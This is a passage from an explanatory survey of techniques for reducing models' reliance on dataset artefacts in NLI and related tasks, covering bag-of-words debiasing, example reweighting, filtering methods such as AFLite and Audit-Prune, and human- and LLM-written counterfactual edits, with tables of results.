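The bag-of-words component worked better. Zhou and Bansal trained a small second network alongside the main one and gave it the words without their order, so that it could learn simple clues but little about how the words fit together. Let F_A be the output computed from both networks and F_G the output from the bag of words alone. Training uses what remains of F_A after removing the part that F_G can account for:

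F_L = F_A − F_G(F_GᵀF_G)⁻¹F_GᵀF_A.

The main network gains little from learning a clue that the bag of words already supplies, because the subtraction removes it. Only the main network makes predictions at test time.

This repair raised accuracy by more than 10 points on the real pairs where negation misleads, and by 9.9 points on a similar test of word overlap. But the model still relied on negation. The overall scores on the balanced test set imply that its accuracy was about 50 points higher on contradictions than on other pairs before the repair, and about 33 points higher afterwards.

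Zhou and Bansal also tried to remove label information from the vectors that represent individual words. The best version gained 4 points on the negation test, lost 2 on MultiNLI overall and did worse on word overlap. They reason that much of the problem lies in how the model combines words. Even if no single vector carries label information, a model can still detect that the same words occur in both sentences.

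Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, applied a similar idea to whole hypotheses. They trained a second classifier to predict the label from the model's representation of the hypothesis, and trained the model to make that prediction harder. They then tested the model on SNLI pairs in which every suspicious phrase in the hypothesis pointed to the wrong label. Accuracy on these hard pairs rose only from 58.9% to 59.9%. Using a list of suspicious phrases to reweight the training examples raised accuracy on the hard pairs to 67.3%, but lowered overall accuracy from 84.5% to 80.9%.

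### Weighting the examples

Giving existing examples different weights avoids adding new text. Serrano and colleagues looked for weights that would satisfy this condition for every common word and every label:

(total weight of examples with the word and the label) / (total weight of examples with the word) = 1 / (number of labels).

A program searched for the weights that came closest to satisfying all the conditions at once, and training then multiplied each example's loss by its weight. Some weights would have to be extreme. In SNLI, for example, "nobody" occurs in 2,368 contradictions and 13 other examples. Those 13 would need twice the total weight of the contradictions, so each would have to count about 364 times as much as a contradiction.

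For the 3,866 SNLI words that the program tried to balance, the average difference between a label's share and one third fell from 0.057 to 0.040. The method worked better on QQP, a collection of question pairs labelled as duplicates or not, where the average difference from an even split fell from 0.154 to 0.047. It failed on MultiNLI, where the difference rose from 0.022 to 0.084. MultiNLI's words were already fairly well balanced, so there was little to improve.

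Serrano and colleagues used a permutation test to find out whether trained models still relied on the words. They took the 50 words most strongly linked to each label and sorted the test examples containing them into two groups. The usual group contains examples with the label that normally accompanies the word, and the unusual group contains examples with a different label. An example with several of the words can belong to both groups. If the model doesn't rely on the words, its correct answers should be spread randomly across the groups. The p-value is the probability that a random spread would give the usual group at least as many correct answers as it actually got.

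Suppose the model gets all six usual examples right and all four unusual ones wrong. There are 210 ways to choose which six of the ten answers are correct, and only one puts all six in the usual group, so the p-value is 1/210, or about 0.005.

The table gives the range over three training runs of RoBERTa. In the third dataset, QNLI, the task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

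| Dataset | p-values, equal weights | p-values, adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2 × 10⁻³⁵ to 2 × 10⁻²³ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| QQP | 2 × 10⁻²⁶ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 8 × 10⁻²⁰ to 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| QNLI | 0.006 to 0.05 | 0.26 to 0.76 |

With weighted data, the evidence of reliance on artefacts was weaker but still overwhelming for SNLI and QQP. RoBERTa's earlier training on general text can't be the only cause, because networks trained from scratch on the weighted data also showed strong bias. Ordinary accuracy changed by only about a point.

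A p-value measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect, so these results don't show how much reliance fell. Some of the difference between the groups may also have other causes. An SNLI caption rarely says what someone's favourite thing is, so a non-neutral example with "favorite" may be odd or mislabelled, and any model might get it wrong.

Serrano and colleagues offer two main explanations for the remaining bias. First, giving a few unusual examples a large weight doesn't make them more varied, so a model still learns more about the usual cases. Second, the weights made word pairs less balanced. In a sample of 200 SNLI word pairs, the average difference between a pair's label shares and the overall shares rose from 0.059 to 0.122. A model could use the pairs to recover much of the label information that the weights had removed from single words.

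Word pairs can't be the full explanation, because they also became less balanced in QNLI, where the evidence of bias in RoBERTa disappeared. Serrano and colleagues conclude that changing the distribution of existing training data may not be enough to remove bias from models. Their conclusion is plausible, but SNLI is a weak test of it because the weights removed only about 30% of the average imbalance in its words.

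### Filtering out easy examples

Filtering deletes examples whose labels are easy to guess. Liu and colleagues listed patterns of up to three words, possibly with gaps between them, such as "There … no". They deleted every SNLI training pair containing a pattern whose share with one label exceeded a threshold, then balanced the labels. For comparison, they deleted the same number of pairs at random. In their easy test pairs, all the suspicious patterns pointed to the correct label. These are the results for ESIM, an NLI model from before BERT:

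| Training pairs kept | Deleted | All test pairs | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 87.6% | 97.6% | 68.2% |
| 67% | Random | 86.9% | 97.3% | 67.9% |
| | Suspicious | 86.2% | 92.1% | 70.9% |
| 44% | Random | 85.9% | 97.2% | 64.2% |
| | Suspicious | 83.8% | 88.2% | 68.8% |
| 20% | Random | 83.6% | 96.6% | 62.2% |
| | Suspicious | 78.6% | 79.4% | 63.6% |
| 4% | Random | 76.8% | 94.6% | 48.9% |
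| | Suspicious | 65.3% | 62.5% | 53.8% |

Filtering always beat random deletion on the hard pairs, so the model relied less on the deleted patterns. But only the two mildest filters beat the full dataset, and by less than 3 points. The gap between easy and hard pairs was smallest under the strictest filter, mainly because accuracy on the easy pairs collapsed, yet Liu and colleagues treat a smaller gap as a success. The gains on hard pairs were even smaller on MultiNLI.

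Deleting only the contradictions with "nobody" would create the kind of reverse artefact that Gururangan and colleagues warned about. Deleting every example with the word avoids this but prevents the model from learning how "nobody" works in a sentence, a risk that Gardner and colleagues point out. Liu and colleagues reply that they mostly remove longer expressions, such as "There are no", and leave "no" in other sentences. This helps with "no" but not with "Nobody", because that single word is itself one of their strongest patterns.

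Dataset cartography, which Swayamdipta and colleagues introduced in 2020, filters data without a list of phrases. It tracks a model's predictions for each example during training and selects the ambiguous examples, for which the model's confidence in the correct label fluctuates. Gardner and colleagues found that far fewer words had a detectable link to a label in SNLI's ambiguous examples than in a random sample of the same size. Both weak and strong links were reduced. Swayamdipta and colleagues had already found that models trained on ambiguous examples did better on new kinds of data. Fewer artefacts may partly explain this, but the ambiguous examples also differ from the rest in difficulty.

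AFLite, from the same year, uses a language model to turn each example into a fixed list of numbers. It trains many simple classifiers on these numbers and repeatedly deletes the examples they predict best. This can remove artefacts that nobody has identified, but it doesn't separate examples that are easy because of an artefact from those that are easy for a good reason.

Namjoo and colleagues designed a more targeted filter, Audit-Prune, for TruthfulQA's pairs of true and false answers. It gives each pair a score based on the six surface features of their audit:

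score = Σ |weight of feature| × |difference between the two answers|.

The sum includes only features on which the pair differs in the same direction as the whole dataset. The program deletes the pair with the highest score, recalculates everything and repeats until the AUC falls to 0.53. It then restores any pair that doesn't push the AUC back above that limit. This kept 476 of the 790 pairs and reduced the AUC from 0.715 to 0.528. AFLite left the AUC at 0.603 with the same number of pairs, although the comparison favours Audit-Prune because it uses Audit-Prune's own six features.

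They also tested whether filtering reduced reliance on the cues. For each of nine language models, they trained a simple classifier on the model's representations of TruthfulQA's answers. They then tested it on 131 new questions with the cues reversed, so that the false answers were long, hedged and negative and the true ones were short, positive statements. Average accuracy was 49% after training on all of TruthfulQA, 43% after training on 476 random pairs and 59% after training on the 476 selected pairs. On 131 questions with naturally written answers, accuracy did not change significantly for any of the nine. This is good evidence that filtering reduced reliance on the cues, but some reliance remained. The classifier based on Llama 3.2 improved from 27% to 45%, which is still worse than guessing.

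### Edits that change the label

Gardner and colleagues examined existing label-changing edits to BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, and IMDb film reviews. In BoolQ, the median edit sensitivity was 0.43, close to the 0.5 they recommend in their Proposition 1. Many words in the original questions had a detectable link to an answer, but almost none in the edited questions did. In IMDb, the sensitivity was 1.0, and the edited reviews had about as many words with a detectable link to a label as the originals.

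The IMDb edits may still have been useful, because Gardner and colleagues looked at the edited reviews separately from the originals. Suppose 67% of the original reviews containing some irrelevant word are favourable. If editors reverse every verdict but leave the word alone, 33% of the edited reviews containing it are favourable. Each set is biased, but when they are combined, 50% of the reviews containing the word are favourable. Words that editors insert to change the verdict, such as "boring", keep their usual link to the label.

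Kaushik and colleagues found this effect when they trained simple classifiers on original and edited film reviews together. "Romantic" and "horror" had been among the strongest predictors of a review's verdict, but editors had no reason to change these words, so the words stopped being predictive in the combined data.

For SNLI, workers wrote two new premises and two new hypotheses for each original pair, one for each of the other labels. The original hypothesis therefore appeared with all three labels. They earned $0.65 per edit, and each sentence took about four minutes in pilot studies. A classifier that saw only hypotheses labelled 60.2% of ordinary SNLI pairs correctly after training on 8,300 original examples, but 44.0% after training on a mixture of the same size with edits. BERT, which saw both sentences, gave these results:

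| BERT's training data | Original SNLI pairs | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 original pairs | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 1,700 original pairs and 6,600 edits | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 500,000 original pairs | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

The 20-point gain on edited premises is strong evidence that BERT relies less on cues in the hypothesis, since the hypothesis alone can't determine the label in those examples. Even training on 60 times as many ordinary examples did not produce the same improvement. But the training and test edits came from the same project, so BERT may partly have learned how these workers edit.

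Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on a dataset of SNLI pairs and edited versions of them, then tested it on other data. Its accuracy on MultiNLI was no better than after training on the same number of ordinary SNLI pairs. On the negation stress test, which appends the same meaningless phrase to each hypothesis, its accuracy was lower than after training on only the 1,700 original pairs without their edits. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. The edited dataset was also less varied because the edits were small. It contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in ordinary SNLI data of the same size.

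Editing worked better on film reviews. BERT was 4 to 5 points more accurate on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp texts after training on 3,400 reviews, half of them edited, than after training on 3,400 original reviews. One possible reason is that a review contains many irrelevant words that the editor leaves unchanged, while most of the words in a short NLI hypothesis matter.

### Why small edits can mislead

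*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) explains how edits can make a model worse. In one example, the premise describes a woman's two children eating a pizza, and the hypothesis says that the two children near her are eating something. An editor turns this entailment into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". Every other word, including "two", now occurs once with each label. A model trained on such pairs can learn to rely only on the verb, and will then miss the contradiction when "two" becomes "three".

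One analysis uses a simplified linear model with genuine features, whose link to the label always holds, and spurious ones. If editors change every genuine feature, the model learns to ignore the spurious ones. If they change only some, the unchanged genuine features look just as irrelevant as the spurious ones. When the genuine and spurious features are equally strong overall, the edits must cover about 77% of the genuine features' strength, measured by the squared distance between the class averages, or the model does worse than it would without any edits.

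Joshi and He trained RoBERTa on 700 SNLI pairs and 700 edits that only inserted words. It correctly labelled 79.3% of pairs with insertions, compared with 74.9% after training on 1,400 ordinary pairs. On pairs whose labels changed through negation, its accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 69.3% after ordinary training. Including more types of edit in a training set of fixed size improved accuracy on MultiNLI. They also report that crowdworkers' edits to SNLI strengthened its existing links between negation and contradiction and between shared words and entailment. Editors' habits can create artefacts, just as the original writers' habits did.

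### Edits by programs and language models

Programs can make these edits more cheaply. In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, Wang and Culotta (2020) replaced words much as synonym randomisation does, but they used antonyms and reversed the label. In "This was a free book that sounded boring to me", the program replaces "boring" with "interesting" and changes the label from negative to positive. "Free", which occurred mostly in negative reviews, now appears in a positive one too.

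To decide which words to replace, the program looks for two sentences with opposite labels that are nearly identical apart from one strongly predictive word in each. The method raised a simple classifier's accuracy on human-edited reviews by 12 to 25 points. It suits sentiment classification, where swapping in an antonym usually reverses the label, but not NLI. For instance, replacing "tall" with "short" in a neutral hypothesis would normally leave it neutral.

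Larger edits might avoid the lack of variety that limits human editing. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model rewrite reviews more freely while steering them towards the opposite sentiment. In some settings, models trained on these rewrites did better than models trained on human edits, both on similar reviews and on other kinds of text.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* describes an automatic process that starts from the word pairs most strongly linked to each label. GPT-5 mini changed each premise as little as possible to make a new label correct and left the hypothesis unchanged. Two language models had to approve each edit. Román Jaimes then trained ELECTRA-Small further on 14,631 edited pairs and their originals. Consistency is the share of cases in which the model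 labels both the original pair and its edited version correctly.

| Training | Ordinary SNLI accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.4% | 63.5% |
| Further training on originals and edits | 84.1% | 81.0% |
| Further training on originals, edits and ordinary SNLI pairs | 88.4% | 81.0% |

The third version added as many ordinary pairs as originals and edits combined, and drew a new sample of them for each pass through the data. This prevented most of the loss in accuracy on ordinary pairs without reducing consistency, so it is a useful addition to any repair that trains on unusual examples.

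The gain in consistency is weaker evidence of general improvement, because the same process produced the training and test edits. Román Jaimes did not test the model on MultiNLI or on edits made by people. The process also never changes a label to neutral. After editing, half the hypotheses with "nobody is" are contradictions and half are entailments, so the phrase still rules out neutral. A model that recognised GPT-5 mini's wording in a premise could rule out neutral in the same way. Including neutral among the target labels would remove both clues.

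### Choosing and combining repairs

Repeating counter-examples and deleting suspicious phrases both require a list of artefacts, which is unlikely to be complete. Human editors don't need a list, although they may keep changing the same few features. The bag-of-words component doesn't need one either, but it can make a model rely less on words that matter. AFLite and cartography depend on the classifier or model used to select the examples.

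Most repairs that reduced reliance on artefacts also lowered accuracy on ordinary test sets. The loss was 1.0 point for the language model's edits mixed with ordinary pairs, 1.4 each for the bag-of-words component and ESIM's mildest filter, 3.6 for Liu and colleagues' phrase-guided training, and 4.3 for human edits at equal dataset size. These figures come from different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Some loss is expected, because a model can use the artefacts to score higher on ordinary test sets.

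Combining repairs doesn't always help. Zhou and Bansal gained nothing more by adding counter-examples to the bag-of-words component, but the most successful method in UNMASK combined a change to training with extra weight on rare examples. Paraphrasing could supply the variety that several of these methods lack. Paraphrases of edited pairs would add new word sequences. Paraphrases of the 13 unusual examples with "nobody" would give a model more to learn from than giving those 13 sentences enormous weights, as long as researchers paraphrased the contradictions at the same rate.

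Synonym swaps can undo filtering if they are made afterwards. If a filter deletes every example containing "nobody", a later swap may change "no one" to "nobody" and restore the deleted pattern. Swapping first avoids this, provided that the filter uses counts from the reworded text.
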